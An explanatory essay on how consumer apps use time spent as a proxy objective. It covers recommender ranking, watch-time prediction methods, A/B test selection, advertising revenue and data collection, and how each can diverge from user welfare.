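# Time spent as a proxy objective in consumer apps, and how it diverges from users' interests

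## Why do consumer apps use time spent as an objective?

Time spent is the number of minutes a person actively uses an app. Social networks, video services and other consumer app companies record it for every user, and many use it to decide what to show people and whether a new version of the app is better. They reason that people stay with things they find useful or enjoyable, so more minutes should mean the app is serving them better. Critics reply that people also stay out of habit or weak self-control, and that a company that keeps increasing time spent will eventually make its users worse off.

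Many of these apps are free and make their money from advertising, so their owners have a reason to increase time spent whether or not users benefit. An outsider who sees a company trying to increase time spent cannot easily tell whether it is doing so for revenue or because it believes the time is good for users.

### Basic terms

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. YouTube uses one to choose the rows of videos on its homepage. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes how such a system narrows a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500 plausible ones, scores each for the particular user, and shows the highest scorers.

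Most of the score comes from predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Liking a wedding photo is engagement under this definition, and so is looking at a recipe for forty seconds without tapping anything. Other definitions are narrower. Thorburn and colleagues count viewing time, which they call dwell time, as engagement, but *Ranking by engagement* (2023), by the economist Tom Cunningham, uses the word only for single actions and treats a user's total time as a separate measure.

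A *proxy objective* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a restaurant owner who cannot ask every diner about the food might judge the cooking by how many plates come back empty.

For apps, the hard-to-measure goal is *user welfare*, or how much better or worse off the app leaves its user, given what else the user could have done with the time. A film that adds to a student's welfare on a free evening may subtract from it on the night before an exam, even if it is just as enjoyable. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) write the net benefit of each item as *v* − *W* (leaving aside a term for diminishing returns), where *v* is the item's value to the user and *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing away from the platform.

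Time spent can serve as a proxy for users' welfare only if we assume *revealed preference*, the idea that what people choose shows what they want. A shopper who buys the same coffee every week, for example, presumably likes it. Kleinberg and colleagues test this assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to think the guest wanted more.

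The guest's *reflective preference* is what they would say they want if they stopped to think. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) takes the underlying distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated first-order desires, which simply arise in us, from second-order desires, which we endorse when we consider them. The two conflict when a person wants to keep scrolling at midnight but wishes she did not want to, and her phone records only the scrolling.

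### Three roles that time spent can play

People who accuse a company of "optimising for time spent" may mean any of three practices. Managers can make time spent a company target, with a number of minutes for teams to reach by a set date. Analysts can use it to judge A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product, and count the version with more minutes per user as better. Engineers can train a ranking model to predict how long a user would watch each video, then order the videos by that estimate.

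YouTube is the standard example of an app that predicts time spent. Its system ranks videos by expected watch time, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms*; until 2012 it ranked them by the chance of a click. Time can also enter a model less directly, as a way to tell good visits from poor ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a ranking system in which engineers reward items that lead into deeper sessions. They treat a "shallow closeup" as a bad sign. This is when a user opens an item, leaves it before a threshold time, and does nothing purposeful afterwards. The threshold differs between types of user.

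Meta uses time spent as a yardstick in its statements to investors. In October 2025 it credited its recommender systems with "higher quality and more relevant content", which it said had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based network. Three months later, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief Susan Li credited another round of changes with a 20% rise in time on Threads. Better content could explain the increases reported in October, but so could content that was merely harder to put down, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from time figures alone.

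A company can drop one of these practices and keep the others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over harm to young users. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he said that Meta had once set goals for time spent and that he later decided against giving teams such goals. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, then showed jurors internal "milestones" on which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximise scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. It is debatable whether the milestones were in effect targets. But even by Zuckerberg's account, Meta still treated time spent as a sign of value after it stopped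 setting time goals for teams. His testimony does not establish what Instagram's ranking models predict.

### Why minutes are convenient

Engagement gives feedback on every post in the feed within seconds, which makes it easier to optimise than the goals a company ultimately cares about. Cunningham reports that the leaders of large platforms care most about long-run *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of short-term engagement to get it. But retention is slow to observe, and nobody can see how much a single post contributed to it. Narayanan similarly argues that advertising revenue and user happiness are of little use as goals for an algorithm that must decide what to show one person at one moment.

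Another advantage of time spent over likes and comments is that apps can measure it for every user. Many people never press a button or answer a survey, but the app can still record how long they looked. Time is also measured in a single unit, so analysts can add it up across posts, sessions and countries. Cunningham says that individual teams often receive short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

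Quick results on time spent can mislead, because a test that stops after a week or two can miss much of a change in habits. Cunningham describes a 2018 experiment in which Facebook removed most of its ranking for some users. After ten days their time on the site had fallen by 3%, and it still seemed to be falling when the analyst wrote up the result. When Meta ran a similar comparison for three months in 2020, showing people the newest posts first, time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The two experiments differed in design, so the longer duration does not explain the whole gap between 3% and 20%.

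### The advertising arithmetic

For an app that sells advertising, minutes are also a factor in income:

daily advertising income = users × minutes per user × adverts per minute × price per advert

A hypothetical app has 100 million daily users who each spend 40 minutes a day on it. It shows one advert every two minutes and charges advertisers half a cent for each. Over 4 billion minutes of use a day, it shows 2 billion adverts and earns $10 million. If a change in ranking adds four minutes per user and nothing else changes, income rises by $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The last column below shows what happens if the same change also drives away a tenth of the users.

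| | Starting point | 10% more minutes | 10% more minutes, 10% fewer users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 million | 100 million | 90 million |
| Minutes per user | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Adverts per minute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price per advert | $0.005 | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Income per day | $10.0 million | $11.0 million | $9.9 million |

Meta's accounts fit the formula well. Advertising brought in $58.1 billion of its $59.9 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The company showed 18% more adverts than a year earlier at a 6% higher average price, which together imply growth of about 25%, and advertising revenue grew by 24%. Li attributed the extra adverts mainly to growth in engagement and users, and to a lesser degree to changes in how many adverts the apps carry. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 10% more adverts and a 14% higher price, which again imply growth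 of about 25%, and revenue grew by 26%. Daily users rose by only 3% in that year, so each person saw roughly 7% more adverts, because they used the apps for longer, the apps showed adverts more densely, or both.

Price contributed more than volume in that last quarter, and time is not the only way to raise revenue. Li said that in the second half of 2025, Facebook earned nearly four times as much from moving adverts between users and sessions as from adding more adverts. How platforms charge matters too. Some charge by the number of people who see an advert, while Facebook and X more commonly charge when a user clicks or buys. One company may therefore care more about long sessions and another about active ones, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

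Over a single quarter, with the other factors fixed, Meta profits more when people spend more time on its apps. Zuckerberg told the jury that people misunderstand the business when they think Meta profits more the more it pushes people to maximise their time. He may be right over several years, since users who feel ill-served can leave, and the last column of the table then applies.

### The platforms' case

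The companies mainly argue that people return to what is useful to them. Zuckerberg testified that his "basic assumption" is that people will do more of something if it is valuable. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued at the same trial that profiting at the expense of people's well-being is bad for the company in the long run.

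There are good reasons to assume that people who spend longer on an app are getting more value from it. Kleinberg and colleagues, who criticise this assumption, show that it holds for a user with no impulsive side. That user stays only while the platform is worth more to them than the alternative, so longer sessions mean happier users. Their model then adds an impulsive self, which breaks the link. Personalised ranking can also bring measurable benefits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) than a plain bestseller order, though some buyers gained much more than others. Cunningham reports that when platforms compare feeds ranked by engagement with chronological feeds, people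 with ranked feeds stay longer and use the service on more days, with daily active users typically 1% to 9% higher in the long run.

Retention is better evidence than minutes, because a person who returns next week has had time to think. But it is still a record of behaviour, and people also return to products they are addicted to, as smokers do. Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg conceded that this can be true but said he did not think it applied to Instagram. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which estimates how much viewing Netflix's recommender adds, notes that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. It makes no precise claim about welfare, however, because different mechanisms could produce the same choices and would have different implications for how well off viewers are.

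### Goodhart's law and the meaning of "diverge"

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. In the restaurant example, an empty plate usually means the diner liked the food, as long as nobody is trying to influence the count. Once the owner pays the cook by the empty plate, the cook can raise the count by improving the food or by shrinking the portions, and shrinking the portions is easier. YouTube had the same problem when it used clicks as a target, and misleading thumbnails filled the site until the company changed the measure.

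The law describes a tendency, so it does not show that time spent and user welfare have diverged in any particular app. They *diverge* when a change to the app raises time spent and lowers welfare. Suppose that autoplay keeps a viewer watching for ten more minutes, which she values at $1, and she loses ten minutes of sleep, which she values at $1.50. Her time spent has risen and her welfare has fallen by 50 cents, while the company has earned two and a half cents at the advertising rates in the example above. The change counts as divergence even if the earlier part of the evening was worth enough to her that she is still better off with the app than without it.

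A weak correlation between time and welfare across users does not imply that a change which raises time will lower welfare, and a strong correlation does not rule this out. The correlation might be weak simply because some people have more free time than others, and a better catalogue could still raise both minutes and welfare for everyone. Conversely, suppose an app's heaviest users gain the most from it, and a new feature adds ten minutes to every user's day while lowering every user's welfare by the same small amount. The correlation stays the same, because shifting everyone's figures by a constant does not alter it, but every user is worse off. A company that checks only whether its heaviest users benefit most would miss this harm. Detecting it takes an experiment that changes the app and measures both time and welfare afterwards.

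Companies know that engagement is an imperfect proxy, and they combine it with other measures. Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Even TikTok, which they say gives priority to retention and time spent, ranks videos with a score of the same general form as its rivals'. Such scores typically include terms for quality and rule-breaking. Thorburn and colleagues' simplified example, which Brown reprints, adds points for signals such as likely comments and expected dwell time, and subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Cunningham reports that when Facebook demoted several kinds of bait, its experiments showed higher long-run retention in most cases, so these corrections can help both the company and its users.

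The penalties in that example are all for defects in the item. None lowers the score of a well-made video because the viewer meant to stop an hour ago. Real scoring formulas have many more terms, and some may do this, but the published outline of the standard design includes no such penalty.

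## How does time spent enter a ranking system?

Engineers can build time spent into a ranking system by giving predicted viewing time a weight in the score that orders the videos. Even without any measure of time in the score, users can end up spending a little longer in the app every year if its makers keep the changes that increase time spent in A/B tests.

### One request, step by step

When someone opens a video app, the company's servers first have to cut the catalogue down to a manageable number of candidates. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with two models, one that finds candidates and one that ranks them. Some newer systems have an extra stage. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, a "rough ranking" model reduces the number of candidates before another model does the "full ranking", according to *DADF*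 (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026).

The ranking model predicts what this man would do with each remaining video. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs used at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, including the user's past behaviour, the video's length, category and creator, the time of day and the type of device. One model often makes several predictions at once. *Hierarchical Exponential—Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at VK, a Russian social network, that has separate outputs for clicks, likes, shares and watch time and must respond within 30 milliseconds.

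A *value model* then combines the predictions into one score per video, usually a weighted sum whose weights reflect how much the company cares about each action. Fixed rules then adjust the order, for example to stop one creator from filling the screen or to push down posts that probably break the platform's policies. Facebook kept both kinds of rule in its 2018 experiment, even for users whose feeds it otherwise stopped ranking.

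The app plays the top video and logs what the man does. If he watches for 50 seconds, that becomes a training example, and engineers retrain the model on many millions of examples like it. Xiaohongshu trains its model on these examples continuously, as they arrive. The log has no result for videos the app never showed him, such as a documentary ranked 400th that he might have loved, so each new model learns mainly from what earlier models chose.

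### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

In March 2012, YouTube announced that from the following week time watched would be the leading signal and clicks a secondary one. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old click-based method to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it.

In August YouTube explained in more detail that the new system favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on YouTube, including time spent on whatever they watched next. A two-minute clip that led into an hour of viewing could therefore outrank a ten-minute film after which people left. YouTube extended the policy to search later that year, as Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported.

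YouTube said that people clicked less and watched more, and that viewing time rose immediately. It took this as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. Fewer abandoned videos probably did make the site better, since hardly anyone wants to open a video with a misleading thumbnail. But the rise in viewing time cannot confirm that viewers were happier, because viewing time is what YouTube was trying to increase. YouTube also gave a commercial reason in the August post. The average household watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted to become a more important part of people's lives.

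YouTube later told Business Insider that its watch time kept growing by 50% a year (*The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*). That figure covers the whole site over years when its audience and catalogue were also growing, so it does not isolate the effect of the ranking change.

### How a click model can predict minutes

By 2016 YouTube was estimating how long a person would watch each video if shown it. Covington and colleagues did this by altering *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. The method produces a number *x* for each case, and *e* to the power *x* gives the odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.

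An *impression* is one showing of a video to one person. Take *N* impressions, of which *k* led to a click. A model that counts every impression once learns these odds:

ordinary odds = *k* / (*N* − *k*)

The YouTube engineers counted each clicked impression in proportion to the minutes watched and each unclicked one once. A click followed by four minutes of viewing therefore had the same influence as four ordinary clicks. If the clicked impressions led to *T* minutes in total, the odds become:

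weighted odds = *T* / (*N* − *k*) = (*T* / *N*) × 1 / (1 − *k* / *N*)

The first factor, *T* / *N*, is the average watch time per impression, which is what the engineers wanted. The second is close to 1 when clicks are rare.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch a total of 200 minutes. The ordinary odds of a click are 50/950, or 0.05. Weighting each click by the minutes watched changes the odds to 200/950, or 0.21. The true average is 200/1,000, or 0.20 minutes per showing, so the estimate is about 5% too high. To rank videos, the system uses *e* to the power *x* as each video's expected watch time, where *x* is the model's output for that video.

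The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tested this on 100,000 simulated impressions. When one in a thousand led to a click, the estimate matched the true average to within about 0.1%. When half did, the method gave 12.6 for a true average of 6.3. The error also varies between videos. If 2% of people click one video and watch for ten minutes, and 20% click another and watch for one minute, both average 0.2 minutes per impression. The method scores them 0.204 and 0.25, so it slightly favours the one with the more tempting thumbnail.

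Thumbnails would still have a lot of influence even if the estimate were perfect, because people have to click on a video before they can watch it. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) makes this point to video creators, quoting Covington and colleagues' statement that the final ranking objective was "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". Covington and colleagues constantly adjusted that objective in response to A/B tests.

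*Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes weighting by viewing time as common practice and proposes predicting that time directly instead. It uses a family of statistical distributions that allow for many exact zeros alongside a range of positive values, which suits a service where most impressions lead to no viewing. Its stated aim is to maximise revenue through viewing time.

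Full-screen feeds need a different approach because videos start by themselves, so there is no click to weight. Zhao and colleagues say they could not apply YouTube's method directly at Xiaohongshu for this reason. They found that among videos of the same length, viewing times cluster around three seconds, when people swipe away, and around the full length of the video. An average describes this pattern badly. If 60% of viewers leave a one-minute video after three seconds and the rest finish it, the average is about 26 seconds, although nobody stopped there. Their model therefore predicts the distribution of viewing times, using one curve for quick skips and several for longer views, and takes its average as the final estimate.

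### Weighing minutes against likes

A predicted watch time affects the order of a feed only through the weight it has in the value model. In December 2021 the New York Times reported on an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified version of the company's formula:

score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

Each *P* is a predicted probability, *E*(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each *V* is a weight the company chooses. The newspaper published the equation without the weights, so the numbers below are invented. A like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and a play 1. A second of viewing has two possible values, for comparison.

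| | 20-second joke | Five-minute story |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 1% |
| Expected play time | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Chance of a play | 90% | 60% |
| Score at 0.01 points per second | 2.45 | 1.80 |
| Score at 0.05 points per second | 3.05 | 4.20 |

The joke ranks first when a second is worth 0.01 points, and the story ranks first when it is worth 0.05, with the order switching at about 0.024. The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of what to reward. Facebook made such a choice in 2018, when it changed its weights to favour interaction between friends and family. Someone who knows which actions a platform predicts but not how it weighs them cannot work out which of these two videos it would show first.

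### What is known about current systems

YouTube's 2016 design and TikTok's 2021 formula are too old to be reliable guides to what those apps do today. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube has since described a measure called "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five.

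The step that combines predictions has changed too. Earlier systems mostly relied on a formula that engineers tuned by hand. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), a paper from Google, describes a system that uses predictions of short-term behaviour to choose a whole set of recommendations together. Google has deployed it on YouTube with the stated objective of long-term user satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, told the trade publication PPC Land that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own and that the company does not want to assume "all time is valuable".

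In these statements, YouTube no longer presents minutes watched as a sufficient goal, but it doesn't specify how much weight they still have. Behaviour within a session remains an input to the newer system.

The most detailed recent accounts come from companies that run short-video feeds. Engineers at Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu, VK and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, published work in 2025 or 2026 on predicting watch time more accurately. Yang and colleagues at Kuaishou call watch time a "central continuous target". These papers are good evidence that watch-time prediction is still a core part of ranking at several large platforms. But each describes only one component, so readers cannot reconstruct a full ranking score from any of them.

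### Why raw watch time favours long videos

A model that learns from raw minutes watched will recommend too many long videos, because longer videos can be watched for more time. This problem is called *duration bias*. For example, if someone gives up on a ten-minute video after three minutes, then watches a one-minute video to the end, the video she abandoned scores three times as high as the one she finished.

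Dividing watch time by video length favours short videos instead. The abandoned video scores 30% and the finished one 100%, but a ten-second clip also scores 100% if the viewer doesn't swipe away in time. In 2012, YouTube said that some creators had made their videos shorter to raise the percentage watched, while others had made them longer to collect more minutes. It told them that neither would necessarily work, because it was optimising for the length of the whole viewing session.

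A fairer method compares how long a person watched a video with how long people normally watch videos of that length. Engineers can group videos by length and score each view by the share of views in its group that it exceeds. A three-minute view of a ten-minute video scores 0.40 if it is longer than 40% of views in its group. A complete view of a one-minute video scores higher, at 0.80, if it is longer than 80% of views in its group. These *quantile* scores depend on where engineers draw the boundaries between groups, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues point out. For example, almost identical views of a 59-second video and a 61-second video may receive different scores because the videos fall into different groups.

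*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at ByteDance. It compares each view with other people's views of the same video, which accounts for the video's length, popularity and subject. It also compares the view with the same person's views of other videos of similar length, because some people watch nearly everything and others swipe constantly.

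The method combines the two scores by converting each into a position on a standard bell curve, adding the positions, dividing by the square root of two, and converting the result back into a score. If the abandoned video scores 0.40 against other viewers and 0.70 against this viewer's own habits, the positions are −0.25 and 0.52. They combine to 0.19, which gives a final score of 0.58. If the finished video scores 0.80 and 0.90, its final score is 0.93, higher than either score because two independent signs of interest are stronger evidence than one.

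Liu and colleagues tested this on a large short-video platform against the model already in use. The table shows their result alongside the results of three online tests of better watch-time prediction.

| Test | Viewing time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, both comparisons combined | +0.32% | Finished plays +1.11%, skip rate −0.86% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Xiaohongshu | +0.68% | Videos viewed +0.19%, engagement actions −0.06% |
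| Yang and colleagues, Kuaishou full ranking | +0.65% | Completion rate +0.47%, very short views −0.48% |
| Gulevskaia and colleagues, VK | −0.03% | Videos per session +9.26%, dislikes −8.34% |

Only Liu and colleagues set out to remove duration bias. Yang and colleagues corrected a different error, in which their existing model overestimated short views and underestimated long ones. They say they do not estimate interest independently of video length. Gulevskaia and colleagues list duration bias among the problems they leave open.

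Liu and colleagues probably matched people with videos they were more willing to watch, since total viewing time rose along with finished plays. Some of the increase in finished plays could have come from showing people shorter videos, which are easier to finish, but that alone would tend to reduce total viewing time. The gains are small, though a third of a percent is a lot of minutes on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

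The VK result is the most encouraging for users. Over the first month of a six-week test, people saw about 31 videos per session instead of 28.5, skipped fewer of them and pressed dislike less often, while total viewing time hardly changed. So predicting watch time more accurately does not necessarily increase it. Likes rose only 0.10%, so it is hard to say how much more people enjoyed what they saw.

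### What the corrections leave out

Liu and colleagues treat watch time as the sum of three parts: outside influences such as video length, the viewer's true preference, and random noise. Their method removes as much of the outside influence as it can and uses the rest as a signal of preference. But that signal still comes only from viewing. If a woman watches an argument between strangers to the end and later wishes she hadn't, she gets a high score on both comparisons, and the method can't distinguish her from someone who was glad to have watched.

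The comparison with a person's own habits also discards how much they watch overall, which matters for their welfare. Every user's scores average one half by design, so someone who watches for six hours a day has the same average as someone who watches for ten minutes. The model learns only which videos hold each of them longer than usual. This is sensible for choosing the next video, but it means the scores cannot show that a person is watching more than is good for them.

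The tests have the same limitation. Engineers check offline whether a model ranks videos by the time people spent on them, and online they count minutes watched, finished plays and skips. An improvement on these measures shows only that the company can predict viewing better.

### How A/B tests select for time

A hypothetical app shows the newest videos first, without predicting how long anyone will watch. Its designers test product changes and keep any that increase minutes per user. The figures below are invented and assume that the effects of these changes add together.

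| Proposed change | Minutes per user per day | Value to the user per day | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay the next video | +3 | −4 cents | Yes |
| Replace numbered pages with infinite scroll | +2 | −1 cent | Yes |
| Send a notification for every new post | +1 | −2 cents | Yes |
| Add subtitles | +1 | +3 cents | Yes |
| Make search more accurate | −2 | +5 cents | No |

The team keeps four changes, which add seven minutes a day and leave each user 4 cents worse off. It rejects the search improvement because people find what they want and leave sooner. If it had chosen changes by their value to users, it would have kept only the subtitles and the better search. Users would have spent one minute less and been 8 cents better off.

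Autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications add time without improving a single video. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, where a reader might have paused and put the phone down. Notifications bring people back to the app when they were doing something else. Designers can arrive at all three by trying many ideas and keeping the ones that increase time spent, even if no one at the company wants users to lose track of time.

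These features are sometimes useful. Autoplay is convenient for somebody listening to an album while cooking, and a notification may carry a message the user was waiting for. But minutes alone do not distinguish these cases from the harmful ones.

Kuaishou's tests are an example of this kind of selection, although they tested a prediction model and not the design of the app. Yang and colleagues used average time spent per device as their primary measure. In each of three tests, they spent a week checking that the two groups were comparable, then gave the new model to one group for another week. Time spent rose by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199%, and the company then deployed the change to all traffic in all three settings. For a person who spends an hour a day on the app, 0.649% is 23 seconds. Twenty changes of 0.5% would turn that hour into 66 minutes, if every gain lasted.

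The same process can bring time into a value model that has no term for it. Suppose a team scores posts only by predicted likes and comments. It tests ten combinations of weights and keeps the one that produces the longest sessions. The formula still contains only likes and comments, but the team has chosen its weights to increase time. Covington and colleagues adjusted YouTube's ranking objective after A/B tests, which could have had this effect, depending on which results they looked at. Fortune reported in 2019 that two new internal metrics at YouTube, total time on site and "quality watch time", influenced much more than its recommendations.

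A company can judge its ranking model by measures other than time spent. At VK, Gulevskaia and colleagues looked mainly at whether people skipped less, watched past three and ten seconds, and saw more videos per session. They used total viewing time as a guardrail, to check for unwanted side effects. These measures still record behaviour, but a change could succeed without adding minutes.

Design features that pass such tests also change the data engineers use to train the ranking model. Before autoplay, a logged view meant somebody had chosen the video. With autoplay, the app can also log a view when the viewer has left the room or fallen asleep. Unless engineers filter out those minutes, the next model will learn to treat them as signs of interest.

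## How does time on an app increase data collection?

Each extra minute a user spends in an app usually gives the company more information about them. The user may enjoy that minute and still disclose something they would rather have kept private, such as an illness or a failing marriage. Increasing time spent can therefore harm even users who don't regret that time.

### What an app records in the background

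In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Snap and ByteDance, to describe their data practices. The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), a staff report on their answers, distinguishes data that users provide, such as a date of birth, from data that companies gather in the background, usually without users noticing. The background data included viewing history, location and device details such as screen size. The companies tracked between five and 135 measures of how people used each service, averaging 28. Most counted the messages a user sent or received, and at least one logged keystrokes inside its app, which it said helped detect fraud.

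The FTC's findings cover 2019 and 2020, and confidentiality law kept the agency from saying which company did what. Companies' policies are more specific, though they don't show how much a company uses each item. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2022) lists the "time, frequency and duration" of a person's activities, whether the app is in the foreground, and whether the mouse is moving. A copy that ConductAtlas stored in August 2026 still lists time, frequency and duration. TikTok tells users that it automatically collects device identifiers, location-related data and a history of what they have viewed.

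TikTok introduced a separate US privacy policy in January 2026, when a new company began operating the app there (Duong and Naidu, 2026, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*). According to Fortune (2026), TikTok can now collect a user's precise location with permission. It previously took location from the phone's SIM card or internet address.

An app can also derive signals from when each video starts and stops. For example, the time between one start and the next shows how fast someone is scrolling. The table lists the main signals an app can record without any deliberate act by the user, with some guesses a company might make from them.

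| Signal | What it might suggest |
|---|---|
| Viewing time on an item | Interest, or a phone left running on a table |
| Pause or replay | A detail worth a second look, or an interruption |
| Skip | Boredom, or a subject too painful to watch |
| Scroll speed | Hurry, restlessness or a search for something particular |
| Time of day | Working hours and sleeping habits |
| Device | Roughly what the user can afford |
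| Location | Home, workplace, or a visit to a clinic |

### An hour of short videos

Someone who watches 15-second videos for an hour sees 240 of them. Gulevskaia and colleagues point out that the app records a viewing time for every video because the videos play automatically, whereas likes and comments are sparse. Each record pairs a video with what the user did when it appeared, which makes it a *labelled* example of the kind ranking models learn from.

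When someone watches a film, the app can record that she chose it and perhaps that she finished it. She may also pause or rewind, but those records all concern the same film and are little help in predicting whether she would like a cookery programme or a football match.

A user who skips videos can supply more data per hour than one who watches them through. If the short-video user abandons half the videos after three seconds and watches the rest for 15, each takes nine seconds on average and the hour yields 400 reactions. VK also collected more reactions in about the same time, because its improved model led people to watch more videos.

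These reactions overlap a good deal. A person who watches 30 dog videos in a row reveals fewer than 30 separate facts about himself, and his mood that evening may have influenced all of his reactions.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the hypothetical app with 100 million daily users shows 15-second videos, and a change in ranking adds four minutes per user per day. Each user then supplies 16 more reactions a day, or 1.6 billion across the app. Engineers retrain the ranking model on these reactions, which should help it predict what will hold each user's attention. The company can use the same records to predict which adverts each user will click. If both predictions improve, users stay longer and advertisers pay more. The longer sessions produce more records, and the process repeats.

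The FTC describes the same incentive for companies that sell targeted advertising, since engagement gives them more information for targeting adverts and more chances to show them. Most of the companies acknowledged earning money by applying algorithms to personal information, usually indirectly, by improving the services that bring in revenue.

The strength of the loop is harder to determine. In Kuaishou's tests, better predictions of watch time slightly raised time spent, which supports one step of the loop, but VK's test found no such rise. Engineers had redesigned the model in both cases, so neither test shows how much a model improves from more data alone.

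Basic statistics suggests that the gains shrink. Suppose a man finishes 30% of the cookery videos he sees, and a company estimates this rate from his viewing. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the mistake in such an estimate, depends on how many cookery videos he has seen:

| Cookery videos seen | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 4.6 percentage points |
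| 400 | 2.3 percentage points |
| 1,600 | 1.1 percentage points |

Each halving of the error takes four times as many videos, so data from a user's first few weeks should improve the ranking model much more than data from the same number of weeks two years later.

Unlike the system in this example, real systems also learn from other people's viewing, so they can make a decent guess about a newcomer, and his own reactions then add less. But tastes change and creators upload new videos every day, so old records become outdated and new ones keep some value. A company could measure how much the extra data helps by training one copy of its model on all its records and another on a tenth of them, then comparing the two in an A/B test. Without such results, it is plausible but unproven that the loop matters much for a platform that already collects billions of reactions a day.

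### What enjoyable sessions can reveal

Extra viewing may keep revealing private matters long after it stops improving the recommendations. A model can learn someone's main tastes quickly, but rare subjects take time to come up. Suppose one video in 2,000 is about bankruptcy. A user who watches for an hour, or 240 videos, has an 11% chance of seeing at least one. For a user who watches an hour a day for a month, or 7,200 videos, the chance is 97%.

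A user who spends a long time on one video about bankruptcy may just be curious. But the recommender system may then show several more, and if the user watches those too, the company has some basis for guessing that they have money problems, even if they have never typed anything about money.

Data collection can also make time spent diverge from user welfare. Suppose ten extra minutes of viewing are worth $1 more to a user than whatever else he could have done. The data from those minutes also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that his employer learns about his debts, which he would pay $2,000 to prevent. The expected cost is $2, so he is $1 worse off. If the company asked him that evening whether he had enjoyed himself, he would truthfully say yes, and the survey would miss the harm. These figures are invented, and for many people the cost of ten more minutes will be close to zero.

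Most companies in the FTC's study reported inferring information about individuals, most often age, gender and interests. Some also inferred education, marital status, household income, home ownership or the ages of a person's children. Some interest categories, such as "newlyweds" and "divorce support", also indicated marital status. At least one service used people's searches, viewing history and location to infer information for advertising. Very few companies reported collecting or inferring race or ethnicity. The FTC gives sexual orientation and mental health as examples of inferences that could do serious harm.

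A person who leaves "relationship status" blank has chosen to keep it private, and a company overrides that choice if it infers the answer from what she views. Meta said in its 2022 policy that it did not use profile fields about religion, politics or who people are "interested in" to show them adverts. That promise covers what people enter in their profiles, not what their viewing reveals. Among the companies the FTC studied, at least one kept using inferred data for advertising after a user opted out of targeted adverts, while at least one other said it removed the user's whole history, including the inferences.

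Inferences can also be wrong. A divorce lawyer might watch the same videos as a man whose marriage is ending. The FTC found that users generally had no way to see or correct such mistakes.

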